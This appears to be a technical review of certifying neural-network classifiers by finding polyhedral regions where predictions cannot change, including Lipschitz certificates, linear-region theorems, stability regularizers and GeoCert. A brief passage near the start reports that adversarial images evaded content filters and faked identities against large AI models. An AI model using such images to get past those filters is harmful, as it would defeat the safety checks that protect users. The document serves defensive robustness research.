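# Certifying a classifier by finding polyhedra of inputs on which its prediction cannot change

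## What it means to certify a region of inputs

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score (often called a logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. To certify a classifier on a region of inputs is to prove that its prediction is the same at every point of the region. The region is often a polyhedron, which is the set of points satisfying finitely many linear inequalities. Polyhedra are convenient because computers handle linear inequalities well and the most common kind of neural network is piecewise linear.

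Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described how small, deliberately worst-case changes lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The problem persists after more than a decade of work. For *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a technique from 2016 on publicly available image models and found that the altered pictures also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In their tests on faking identities and evading content filters, success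 rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

The obvious way to measure a classifier's robustness is to attack it and count how often its predictions stay the same. In a tutorial by the research group Locus Lab, an attack on a standard image classifier may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Twenty gradient steps reduce the accuracy on a batch of fifty images from 94% to zero. A successful attack proves that the prediction can change, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it can't. The attack tries a few dozen of infinitely many possible changes, and most attacks follow a gradient that can lead to a dead end. Locus Lab warns that a weak attack with badly chosen settings can make a useless defence look good. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, note that many of the defences proposed up to then were later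 broken by new attacks.

### The certificate

Write f_j(x) for the score of class j at input x, and let c be the class that the classifier predicts at some input x0. The margin over a rival class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), and the prediction is c wherever all the margins are positive. A certificate for a region R that contains x0 is therefore a proof that

for every class j other than c, the minimum of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all x in R is greater than 0.

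*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) both define robustness this way. Once the proof exists, R is a certified region. The condition does not mention the true class, so if the classifier is wrong at x0, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout R, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out when they define certification in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

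In most of the literature, R is a ball around x0, containing every input within some distance ε. Its shape depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring distance. The l∞ norm takes the largest change to any single coordinate, so its ball is a box in which each coordinate can change by up to ε independently. This box is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), defined by two inequalities per coordinate. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, so its ball is round and is not a polytope. The perturbation budget is the set of changed inputs available to an attacker. It is usually a ball, and for images researchers often intersect it with the range of valid pixel values. A certified radius is the radius of a ball proved to lie inside a certified region.

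The condition must be checked for every class j, not only the runner-up at x0, because a class with a low score at x0 may gain quickly as the input changes and overtake the predicted class before the runner-up does. With ten classes, there are nine minima to bound. Salman and colleagues solve one optimisation problem per rival class and run them in parallel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) appends an affine layer to the network so that its outputs are the margins, which makes the whole claim a single statement about the signs of those outputs. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification software, each specification instead describes a counterexample. For a robustness claim, the specification is an "or" over the rivals (some other class wins), and a tool proves robustness by showing that no input in the region satisfies it.

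When two classes tie for the highest score, the prediction depends on some arbitrary convention in the code. Croce and colleagues count a tie as a lost decision, since their attacker only has to bring a rival's score level with that of c. The certificate therefore requires c's score to be strictly higher. In exact arithmetic this affects only points on the boundary between classes, but on a computer two programs can round the same score differently and disagree about which class won. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample must now lie exactly in the input region. If its scores meet the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool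 that found it keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it decides every claim when given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They sometimes return "unknown", which is not evidence that the classifier is fragile in that region. In a small example, Locus Lab trains a network to separate twelve points in the plane, puts a square around each, and tries to certify the squares with an incomplete method. The method certifies eight. Three of the other four cross the boundary between the classes. The fourth does not, as the plot shows, but the method's bound is too loose to prove it.

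Among the entrants in the 2026 competition, nnenum is complete for ReLU networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline, looks for a counterexample, then tries a bound that takes little compute, and otherwise returns "unknown". It proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, which may miss the extremes, so its verdict that a property holds is, in its developer's words, "high-confidence but unsound". Yet Ladner and colleagues list 58 incorrect results for nnenum and only 2 for SobolBox, in a count that includes missing counterexamples. A program can have bugs even if the algorithm it implements is sound in exact arithmetic. Completeness is also computationally hard, since deciding every claim about a ReLU network is NP-complete.

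### Linear classifiers and the distance to a hyperplane

For a linear classifier, the inequalities that define a certified region come directly from the weights, without any search. Each score is an affine function of the input, f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j, with a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each class. The margin of class c over a rival j is therefore also affine, with weights w_c − w_j, and it is positive on one side of a hyperplane. The inputs that receive class c lie on the positive side of all these hyperplanes, so they form a polyhedron with at most one face per rival, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *DeepFool*. This polyhedron is the largest region that can be certified for class c.

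The largest ball around x0 inside it follows from the distance between a point and a hyperplane. Take the hyperplane of points z with w·z + b = 0, and an input x. A step δ from x lands on the hyperplane when w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most the length of δ times the dual norm of w. Every step that reaches the hyperplane therefore has length at least

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w),

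and some step attains this length. If l2 measures the step, the dual norm is l2 again. If l∞ measures the step, the dual norm is l1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The l∞ case is easy to see directly. An attacker who may move every coordinate by t does best to push each one in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the total fall is t times the sum of the absolute weights.

That sum grows with the number of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. If the absolute weights average 0.01, their sum is about 31, and a change of 8/255 in every coordinate can lower the margin by nearly 1. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the general version of this argument and treat high dimension as one possible cause of adversarial examples.

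With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these distances. Suppose class c leads the runner-up by 1 and a third class by 3, and the l1 norms of the weight differences are 0.5 and 6. The runner-up's hyperplane is at distance 1/0.5 = 2 and the third class's is at distance 3/6 = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5, determined by the third class even though its score is further behind.

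A neural network built from ReLU neurons is piecewise linear. Each neuron outputs max(0, t), where t is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. The neuron is "on" when t is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which neurons are on, every layer becomes an affine map, and so does the whole network, because a composition of affine maps is affine. The network is therefore a linear classifier on the set of inputs that share this pattern. Each such set is a polyhedron, called a linear region, and finitely many of them cover the input space. The distance formula applies within a linear region, up to its edges. The inputs that receive class c form a union of polyhedra, usually very many, and this union is seldom convex.

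### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

score of A = 2

score of B = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

It is the running example for every method. Each of its on/off patterns gives one affine formula for the margin of A over B.

| Neurons on | Margin of A over B | l1 norm of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 0 |
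| z1 only | 2 − x1 − x2 | 2 |
| z2 only | 2 − x1 + x2 | 2 |
| both | 2 − 2·x1 | 2 |

At the input x0 = (−0.5, 0), z1 and z2 both equal −0.5, so both neurons are off. B scores 0, and the network predicts A with a margin of 2.

To find how large a box around x0 keeps the prediction, it is enough to check the margin at the box's four corners. B's score is a sum of ReLUs of affine functions, so it is convex and reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. A's score is constant, so the margin is smallest at that same corner. Troxell and colleagues use this design, with one constant score and one convex sum of ReLUs, to build test cases whose answers they know in advance.

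For a box of l∞ radius r, the two left-hand corners are (−0.5 − r, r) and (−0.5 − r, −r). Both neurons are off at these corners, and the margin is 2. At the right-hand corner (−0.5 + r, r), z1 = 2r − 0.5 and z2 = −0.5. Once r exceeds 0.25, the first neuron is on and the margin is 2 − (2r − 0.5) = 2.5 − 2r. By symmetry, the margin is the same at the other right-hand corner. It reaches zero at r = 1.25, which is therefore the true l∞ radius of the network at x0. At that radius the scores tie at (0.75, 1.25) and (0.75, −1.25), and every smaller box is safe.

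An attack on the same network can fail even when there are inputs that change the prediction. A box of radius 1.5 contains plenty of inputs that receive class B, but an attack that starts at x0 and follows the gradient of the margin never moves, because both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. Starting from random points in the box would soon fix this particular attack, but a tester has no general way of knowing which fix an attack is missing.

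Checking corners does not carry over to real classifiers. An image with 3,072 coordinates gives a box with 2 to the power 3,072 corners, and the margin of a trained network rarely has the convenient curvature of this one. A cheaper argument needs only a bound on how fast the margin can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the margin over rival j has constant L_j, then at distance r from x0 it is still at least its value at x0 minus L_j·r. So it stays positive at every distance below

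(margin over j at x0) / L_j,

and the smallest of these ratios over all rivals is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early form of this certificate for deep networks, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) states it with a separate constant for each pair of classes. For a linear classifier, L_j is the dual norm of w_c − w_j and the certificate gives the exact distance.

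In the toy network, the steepest pieces of the margin have a gradient with l1 norm 2, so the margin's Lipschitz constant in l∞ is 2 and the certified radius is 2/2 = 1.0. The true radius is 1.25. The difference of 0.25 comes from the flat region around x0, where both neurons are off and the margin stays constant, while the Lipschitz bound is calculated as if the margin fell at its steepest rate starting at x0.

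Cruder constants certify smaller regions. Brau and colleagues state the certificate with one constant L for the whole vector of scores, and in l∞ their formula divides the margin by 2L, to allow for A's score falling while B's rises. Here L is 2 and A's score never moves, so the formula certifies only 0.5. For large networks the certified region shrinks further, because nobody knows the exact constant and the bound that is easy to compute multiplies the constants of the layers. For the toy network's margin that product is 2 × 2 = 4, twice the true value, because it allows for one step raising both z1 and z2 at the maximum rate, when a step that raises one at that rate leaves the other unchanged. The overestimate grows with depth. In a conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the true constant. Replacing the global constant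 with a local one for each input would have gained a factor of only about 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the certified radius and the smallest adversarial change they could find. Because nearly all of the loss came from the bound on the constant, much later work builds networks whose constant is known from the start.

### Checking a region, finding a ball, finding a shape

The literature uses "certify" and "verify" for at least three different jobs, and comparing their results without noticing this leads to confusion.

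In the first, someone supplies the region and the verifier returns yes, no or unknown. For the toy network, it returns yes for the box of radius 1.2 and no for the box of radius 1.3, where the corner (0.8, 1.3) is a counterexample because B scores 2.1 there. VNN-COMP tests this task, with 3,373 instances in its main track in 2026. The region need not be a ball. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, it is the smallest box containing the vectors for many rewordings of a sentence that keep its meaning.

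The second job is to find a certified radius around x0 in a given norm. A complete verifier can do this by bisection. On the toy network, with starting bounds of 0 and 2, it certifies radius 1, rejects 1.5, rejects 1.25 because of the tie, and certifies 1.125; after ten calls the remaining gap is about 0.002. An incomplete verifier works in the same loop if "unknown" counts as a rejection, and the resulting radius is valid but may be too small. Troxell and colleagues compute the exact radius of small networks by solving one optimisation problem per rival to find the nearest input at which that rival ties with the predicted class, then keeping the smallest distance. The Lipschitz certificate also gives a radius, and needs only a single run of the network once the constant is available, but it does not involve a search for the largest radius.

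In the third job the shape is free as well. A ball has to stop in every direction as soon as it meets the boundary in one, and the safe set may extend much further elsewhere. In the toy network, the sum of the two ReLUs is below 2 exactly when z1, z2 and z1 + z2 are all below 2. Class A therefore occupies the polyhedron

x1 + x2 < 2, x1 − x2 < 2, x1 < 1.

The distance formula gives l∞ distances of 1.25, 1.25 and 1.5 from x0 to the polyhedron's three faces, which agrees with the corner check. But the polyhedron is unbounded on the left. For example, the input (−100, 0) is also guaranteed to receive class A, even though it is far outside every safe ball around x0.

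The safe set of a trained network can seldom be described by a few inequalities, so certification methods look for a simpler region inside it. The region should be large, which requires a definition of "large". Two balls around the same input are easy to compare because one contains the other, but two polyhedra may each include inputs that the other leaves out. Polyhedra can be compared by volume, reach in some direction, or the number of real data points inside, and the right measure depends on what the region is for.

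## The linear region around one input, and training to enlarge it

The easiest polyhedron to find around an input is the linear region that contains it, because a single evaluation of the network gives all its inequalities. Croce and colleagues used this region first to certify predictions and then as the basis for a training method. The certificate was too small to be much use on ordinary networks, but the training method stayed useful for longer because it makes networks easier for other verifiers to handle. Researchers still train for a related property.

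### The inequalities from one forward pass

Write W_k for the weight matrix of layer k and β_k for its vector of constants. A neuron's pre-activation is the number that enters its ReLU. In the first layer the pre-activations are W_1·x + β_1, which is already affine in the input. Now let S_1 be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer neuron that is on at x0 and a 0 for every one that is off. As long as the input keeps this pattern, applying the ReLUs is the same as multiplying by S_1, so the next layer's pre-activations are affine in the input too. Repeating the step gives the affine map V_k·x + a_k of every layer:

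V_1 = W_1 and a_1 = β_1

V_{k+1} = W_{k+1} S_k V_k and a_{k+1} = W_{k+1} S_k a_k + β_{k+1}

The last layer's map gives the scores, w_j·x + b_j for class j, as in a linear classifier except that the weights depend on the region. A program can determine each S_k during the evaluation, so one pass through the network is enough. This pass multiplies matrices by matrices, whereas an ordinary evaluation multiplies matrices by vectors. Singla and Feizi (2019) derive the same recursion in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. They point out that using a deep learning library to compute each neuron's gradient would need a separate call for every neuron in the layer.

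Each hidden neuron i has its own affine function v_i·x + a_i, taken from one row of V_k. The neuron keeps its state on the half-space where this function has the same sign as at x0. The linear region Q(x0) is the intersection of these half-spaces over all hidden neurons. A later neuron's affine function is correct only while the earlier neurons keep their states, which they do throughout Q(x0) because their half-spaces are included in the intersection.

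In the toy network, both neurons are off at x0 = (−0.5, 0), so Q(x0) is the wedge where

x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.

Some of the inequalities may be unnecessary. Singla and Feizi note that the network can be the same affine function on both sides of a neuron's hyperplane, for example when the neuron feeds only later neurons that are off on both sides. The recursion still includes that hyperplane as a possible face of Q(x0), so Q(x0) can be smaller than the set on which the network is one affine function.

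### Two distances and a theorem

Croce and colleagues measure two distances from an input x with predicted class c. The distance to the boundary of the region is

d_B(x) = the minimum over hidden neurons i of |v_i·x + a_i| / (dual norm of v_i).

The distance to the decision boundary of the local affine map is

d_D(x) = the minimum over rival classes j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (dual norm of w_c − w_j).

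Both use the formula for the distance from a point to a hyperplane. The formula for d_B gives the distance from x to the region's edge because the nearest hyperplane touches the region. The straight path from x to the nearest point on that hyperplane cannot cross any other hyperplane, since all the others are at least as far away, so that point belongs to Q(x).

The theorem has two cases.

If d_B ≤ d_D, then d_B is a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction. Any input closer to x than d_B lies inside Q(x), where the network's scores are those of the local affine map. That map has no tie between c and a rival at any distance below d_D, so the prediction at this input is still c.

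If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is exactly the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. By the same argument, every input closer than d_D lies in Q(x) and receives class c. The nearest point on the local decision boundary is at distance d_D ≤ d_B, so it also lies in Q(x). The local map matches the network there, so the network also has a tie at that point.

The smaller of the two distances is thus always a certified radius, and when it is d_D, no larger radius can be certified. When d_B is smaller, d_D means little by itself, because the local map's decision boundary may lie outside the region, where the network no longer follows that map.

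At x0 in the toy network, each pre-activation is −0.5 and each v_i has l1 norm 2, so d_B = 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the l∞ norm. The margin is constant on the wedge, so d_D is infinite. The theorem therefore certifies a radius of 0.25, while the global Lipschitz constant gave 1.0 and the true radius is 1.25. The certified radius ends where the first neuron switches on, but the margin is still 2 there and starts to fall only beyond that point.

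The input (0.8, 0) is an example of the other case. Both neurons are on, the margin is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and its slope has l1 norm 2, so d_D = 0.2. The pre-activations are 0.8, so d_B = 0.4. Since d_D is smaller than d_B, the smallest change that produces a tie is exactly 0.2, and moving x1 from 0.8 to 1 achieves it.

For images, the lower bounds can be improved further. An attacker must keep each pixel within its valid range, so the nearest valid image on a hyperplane can be further away than the nearest arbitrary vector on it. This constrained distance has no closed formula, but a program can compute it by solving a convex problem in one variable. The unconstrained distance is never larger, so the program can sort the hyperplanes by unconstrained distance, solve the constrained problem for the nearest few, and stop when no remaining hyperplane can have a smaller constrained distance than the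 smallest found so far. Croce and colleagues found that using the constrained distance raised their lower bounds by 20% on average and sometimes made them exact.

### Singla and Feizi's two certificates

Singla and Feizi arrived at the same certificate for the l2 norm and called it the simplex certificate. It is the distance from the input to the nearest face of the region or local decision boundary. They tested it on a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on MNIST's small images of handwritten digits. It took 0.0037 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for Fast-Lin and 1.26 for CROWN-Ada, two methods that bound the network with linear functions. On a seven-layer network for colour images, the times were 0.039, 12.7 and 20.7 seconds. Singla and Feizi took the times for the other two methods from the original papers, so different hardware may account for part of the gap.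 They compared the methods' speed but not the size of the radii that each one certifies.

Singla and Feizi's other certificate can extend beyond the linear region around x. In a network with one hidden layer, every on/off pattern has its own affine map and its own decision hyperplanes. The nearest adversarial example must lie on one of these hyperplanes, so the smallest distance from x to any of them is a valid certified radius. With N hidden neurons there are 2^N patterns, too many to enumerate. They therefore replace the norm in the denominator of each distance with one upper bound that holds for all patterns, the norm of the first layer's weights multiplied by the norm of the difference between the two classes' output weights. They also let each neuron's state be any number between 0 and 1. The numerator is then linear in the states, and a convex solver can minimise its absolute value.

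On the toy network, this decision boundary certificate comes closer to the true l2 radius at x0, which is 1.5. The simplex certificate gives 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. The decision boundary certificate gives 1, because its numerator is smallest when both neurons are off, where it equals 2, and the product of norms is √2 × √2 = 2.

The order reversed on a real network with 1,024 hidden neurons, which Singla and Feizi trained to tell digits above 5 from digits below 5. The simplex certificate was much larger in every example they show, probably because the relaxed problem allows each of the 1,024 states to be set independently to whatever brings the two scores closest together, even if no input produces that combination. The toy network had only two states to set, and neither could lower the margin at x0. For deeper networks the numerator becomes a polynomial in the states, a case Singla and Feizi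 left open.

### Why the regions are tiny

Each hidden neuron contributes a hyperplane, and d_B depends only on the nearest one. If the distances from an input to 1,024 hyperplanes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the nearest will typically be about 0.01 away, and doubling the number of neurons halves that distance. In a ten-class problem, d_D is a minimum over only nine rival classes. Most nearby hyperplanes are also harmless, because switching one neuron out of a thousand on or off usually changes the slope of the margin only slightly.

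An exact answer requires the decision boundary to be nearer than all of these hyperplanes, so the share of test images with an exact answer roughly indicates how often the regions are large enough to matter. Croce and colleagues computed this share in the l2 norm for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and German traffic signs. The highest share was 1.12%, for a network with one hidden layer on the traffic signs. For convolutional networks, which have several thousand hidden neurons even on a small image, the share was zero on all three data sets.

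### A penalty for nearby hyperplanes

Croce and colleagues responded by changing the network. During training they add a penalty to the usual loss, which they call the Maximum Margin Regularizer. For a training input x with true class y it is

max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D*(x)/γ_D).

The term with d_B is 1 when x lies on the edge of its linear region. It falls linearly to 0 as the distance to the nearest hyperplane grows to γ_B, and stays at 0 beyond that. Rescaling a neuron's weights and constant together does not move its hyperplane, so training has to move the hyperplane to reduce the penalty. In the toy network with γ_B = 0.5, the term is 0.5 at x0. Subtracting 0.5 from both pre-activations would double d_B and bring the term to 0.

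The other term does the same for the decision boundary, using d_D*, the smallest value over the wrong classes j of f_y(x) − f_j(x) divided by the dual norm of w_y − w_j. This value is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when it does not. Without the negative sign, training would push a misclassified input deeper into the wrong class. If the local decision boundary lies outside the linear region, d_D* is no longer a true distance, but Croce and colleagues keep it as a reasonable proxy.

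The constants γ_B and γ_D set how far the two kinds of hyperplane should be from the data. Making γ_D smaller than γ_B favours exact answers, because it pushes the neurons' hyperplanes beyond the decision boundary. When the settings were tuned for robustness, however, equal values worked best, usually at 1.5 to 2 times the radius to be certified.

As defined, the penalty moves only one neuron's hyperplane per input at each step, which is slow. In practice they average it over the nearest hyperplanes, starting with 10% of the number of hidden neurons and decreasing to 2% by the end of training. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, that is about 100 hyperplanes at the start and 20 at the end.

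### What the training achieved

The table gives the share of test images for which the theorem finds the exact l2 radius, and the networks' ordinary test errors, as reported by Croce and colleagues.

| Data and network | Exact, plain training | Exact, with regularizer | Test error, plain | Test error, with regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% | 1.59% | 1.51% |
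| MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.81% | 1.87% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 1.17% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% | 12.27% | 11.15% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% | 11.28% | 12.82% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0% | 0% | 6.73% | 7.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.61% | 10.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% | 10.53% | 11.73% |
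| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0% | 0.09% | 8.86% | 10.30% |

A high share of exact answers, as on traffic signs, means that the decision boundary is closer than the edge of the linear region, not that the network is especially robust. For the regularized one-layer network on traffic signs, the smallest adversarial change has an average length of 0.69, and the regions extend at least that far. For the corresponding MNIST network, the best attack changes the input by an average of 1.69, but the theorem certifies only 0.22 because some neuron switches long before the prediction changes. A verifier by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which uses linear relaxation, certifies an average of 0.69 on the same MNIST network. Also inspecting up to five neighbouring regions raised the theorem's figure to 0.29.

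Where the size of the smallest adversarial change is known exactly, it can be used to test attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, then one of the strongest, searches for the smallest such change, and researchers often treated its result as a measure of robustness. On the traffic-sign network, the change it found was at least 10% larger than the true minimum for 18.5% of the test set, at least 20% larger for 9.1%, and 235% larger in the worst case. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact radii and lower bounds took 1,701.

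To test whether the linear-region term was needed, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term and measured both versions with Wong and Kolter's verifier. On traffic signs, adding the region term raised the ten-layer network's average certified radius from 0.12 to 0.64. On MNIST with one hidden layer, it raised the radius from 0.35 to 0.69, while the average change needed for the attack to succeed stayed at 1.69. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, it raised the certified radius from 0.31 to 0.50 but lowered the change needed for the attack from 1.30 to 0.85. The full penalty may therefore have made that network less robust while making its robustness easier to prove.

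The most useful result came from a different kind of verifier, which describes the network as a mixed-integer program. The program has a yes/no variable for each neuron that might switch within the perturbation budget, and a solver searches over these variables for an adversarial example. Croce and colleagues ran the solver on 1,000 MNIST images with a convolutional network, an l∞ budget of 0.1 and a limit of two minutes per image. On the ordinarily trained network it ran for almost 2,000 minutes, so nearly every image reached the time limit. On networks trained with the regularizer it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images. Although the theorem by itself gives almost no exact answers for convolutional networks, the regularizer had moved the hyperplanes away, which left the solver with far fewer neurons to consider.

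Combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), the regularizer also gave good certified error rates for its time. The robust error is the share of test images that the classifier already gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong within the budget. For the MNIST convolutional network, attacks and proofs both gave a robust error of 3.6%. With adversarial training alone, they could only place it between 3% and 100%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the combined method proved that the robust error was at most 54.2% for changes of 2/255 per pixel, but it raised the ordinary test error to 35.4%, from 24.6% under plain training. Wong and Kolter's training method gave a better bound of 48.0% but a worse test error of 38.9%.

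### Training for stable neurons

For a verifier, it is enough that most neurons are stable, meaning that each is on throughout the perturbation budget or off throughout it, even if the budget does not fit inside one linear region. The verifier can replace a stable neuron with the identity if it is on or with zero if it is off, so it has to consider both cases only for unstable neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that the worst-case running time grows like 2 to the power U, where U is the number of unstable neurons, so stabilising ten neurons can cut the search by a factor of about a thousand.

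Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained for this property directly. For each neuron they compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the pre-activation over the budget, and add the penalty

−tanh(1 + u·l).

If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron is stable, the product u·l is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. In the toy network, z1 ranges from −0.9 to −0.1 over a box of radius 0.2 around x0, and the penalty is −0.80. Over a box of radius 1, z1 ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, and the penalty is 0.99. Xiao and colleagues calculate the bounds with interval arithmetic, which passes a range for each neuron through the layers. These ranges are often wider than the true ones, so some stable neurons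 look unstable, but every unstable neuron is still penalised.

Much of their speed-up came from the simpler measure of making most of the weights zero. With adversarial training alone, a mixed-integer solver proved only 19% of the MNIST images it tried robust at radius 0.1, even with an hour for each. Penalising the size of the weights and deleting the smallest ones raised this to 89%, with two minutes per image. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. At radius 0.1 the solver proved 94.3% of images robust in an average of half a second, and at radius 0.3 it proved 80.7%. On CIFAR-10 it proved 45.9% robust at radius 2/255 and 20.3% at 8/255.

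Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) drop the bounds in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. At each training step they search for a nearby input on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from the original, then train the network to make the two sets of pre-activations more alike. They trained several MNIST networks for a radius of 0.3 and checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing two minutes per image. On the largest, with 1.9 million parameters, the verifier proved 46.3% of images robust at radius 0.2, and 68.7% of neurons were stable. For a network trained with Xiao and colleagues' penalty, the figures were 1.5% and 4.3%.

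The comparison may overstate the newer method's advantage. When Liu and colleagues trained the two smaller networks (under 200,000 parameters) with the older penalty, they proved at most 7% of images robust at radius 0.3, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported 80.7% at that radius. Xiao and colleagues' training method also made the weights sparse, which may explain some of the difference. The two penalties also work well together. Adding the new one to the old raised the share of images proved robust on the large network at radius 0.2 by 87 percentage points and lowered accuracy by half a point.

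Verification can fail even when most of a network's neurons are stable. At radius 0.3, 52.5% of the neurons in the large network trained with the new method alone were stable, but the verifier proved nothing within its two-minute limit because the remaining neurons were far too many for an exhaustive search. The network's accuracy under a 100-step attack was still 91.9%.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) applies the idea beyond classifiers. It trains small networks to replace computationally demanding functions in optimisation problems, where unstable neurons slow the solver in the same way. One of Tsay's penalties measures how far each neuron is from being stable, which is the smaller of u and −l when the neuron is unstable and zero otherwise. For z1 on the toy box of radius 1, this penalty is 1.5, and it falls steadily as either bound approaches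 zero. Xiao and colleagues' penalty is almost flat at that point, so its gradient gives training little guidance. Tsay found that their penalty consistently produced worse models and suggests the weak gradient as the reason.

A related penalty on the width of the bounds roughly halved the number of unstable neurons on two of Tsay's test functions. Across the experiments, the new penalties reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude. At the weakest setting, the bound-width and stability penalties lowered the average test error, but at the strongest setting they multiplied it by 2 to 11. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) also reports faster solving with ordinary weight regularization, and tracks the number of linear regions and the share of stable neurons. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (October 2026)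 still lists training for stable neurons among the ways to make verification scale.

Training for large linear regions to serve as certificates themselves seems to have stopped. One later regularizer instead enlarges a polyhedron defined by linear bounds on the margins. Theoretical work on linear regions continues. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a measure of how densely the regions' boundaries are packed around the data. They express it approximately as a sum over neurons, in which a neuron counts for more when its pre-activation is close to zero and changes quickly with the input. The ratio of the pre-activation's size to its rate of change gives a hyperplane's distance in d_B. They prove that a low density limits how much the network's output varies over the data. They also reproduce an earlier finding by Humayun and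 colleagues that the regions near the training data become sparser late in training, at about the time robustness to attacks improves.

This density is an average over inputs and neurons, so it gives no guarantee for any one input. Even in a network with sparse boundaries, a single hyperplane close to x makes d_B small.

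## Joining neighbouring linear regions up to the decision boundary

A certificate based on a single linear region ends where the first neuron switches, usually long before the prediction changes. The network is also affine on the other side of that edge, so a program can work out the next region's inequalities and extend the search into it. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduces GeoCert, an algorithm that searches linear regions this way, nearest first, until it reaches the decision boundary. The distance from the input to that boundary is the exact radius within which the prediction cannot change. If GeoCert runs out of time before reaching the boundary, it still has a valid certified radius, and a longer search can only increase it.

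### How linear regions fit together

The regions opened so far form a union of polytopes, and the radius of the largest ball around the input that fits inside the union is the distance to the nearest point on the union's boundary. For a single polytope, this distance is easy to find because it is the smallest distance to any of the bounding hyperplanes. For a union, it can be much harder to find because overlapping polytopes can cut each other's faces into a huge number of pieces.

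Jordan and colleagues use slabs to prove that the boundary of a union of polyhedra can have far more pieces than there are inequalities describing the polyhedra. A slab is the set of points between two parallel hyperplanes. In their construction, many thin slabs pass through one thick slab at different angles, so the thick slab's two faces are on the boundary of the union only in the gaps between the thin slabs. In three dimensions, ten thin slabs can divide each face into 56 pieces. In ten dimensions, a hundred thin slabs can divide each face into about two trillion pieces, although 202 inequalities describe all the slabs. With k slabs in n dimensions, the number of pieces can grow like k^(n−1).

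Linear regions never overlap in this way because they form a polyhedral complex, which is a collection of polytopes in which any two that meet do so in a face of both. A face of a polytope is the part of it where some of its inequalities hold with equality, and a facet is a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope, like the side of a square. Two squares form a complex if they share a whole side, but not if they overlap or touch along half a side.

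Each facet in a complex either separates two polytopes and lies inside the union, or belongs to only one and lies entirely on the boundary. Each inequality contributes at most one facet, so the boundary has at most as many pieces as the polytopes have inequalities in total. A solver can find the distance to each piece with one convex program, which is linear for l∞ and quadratic for l2.

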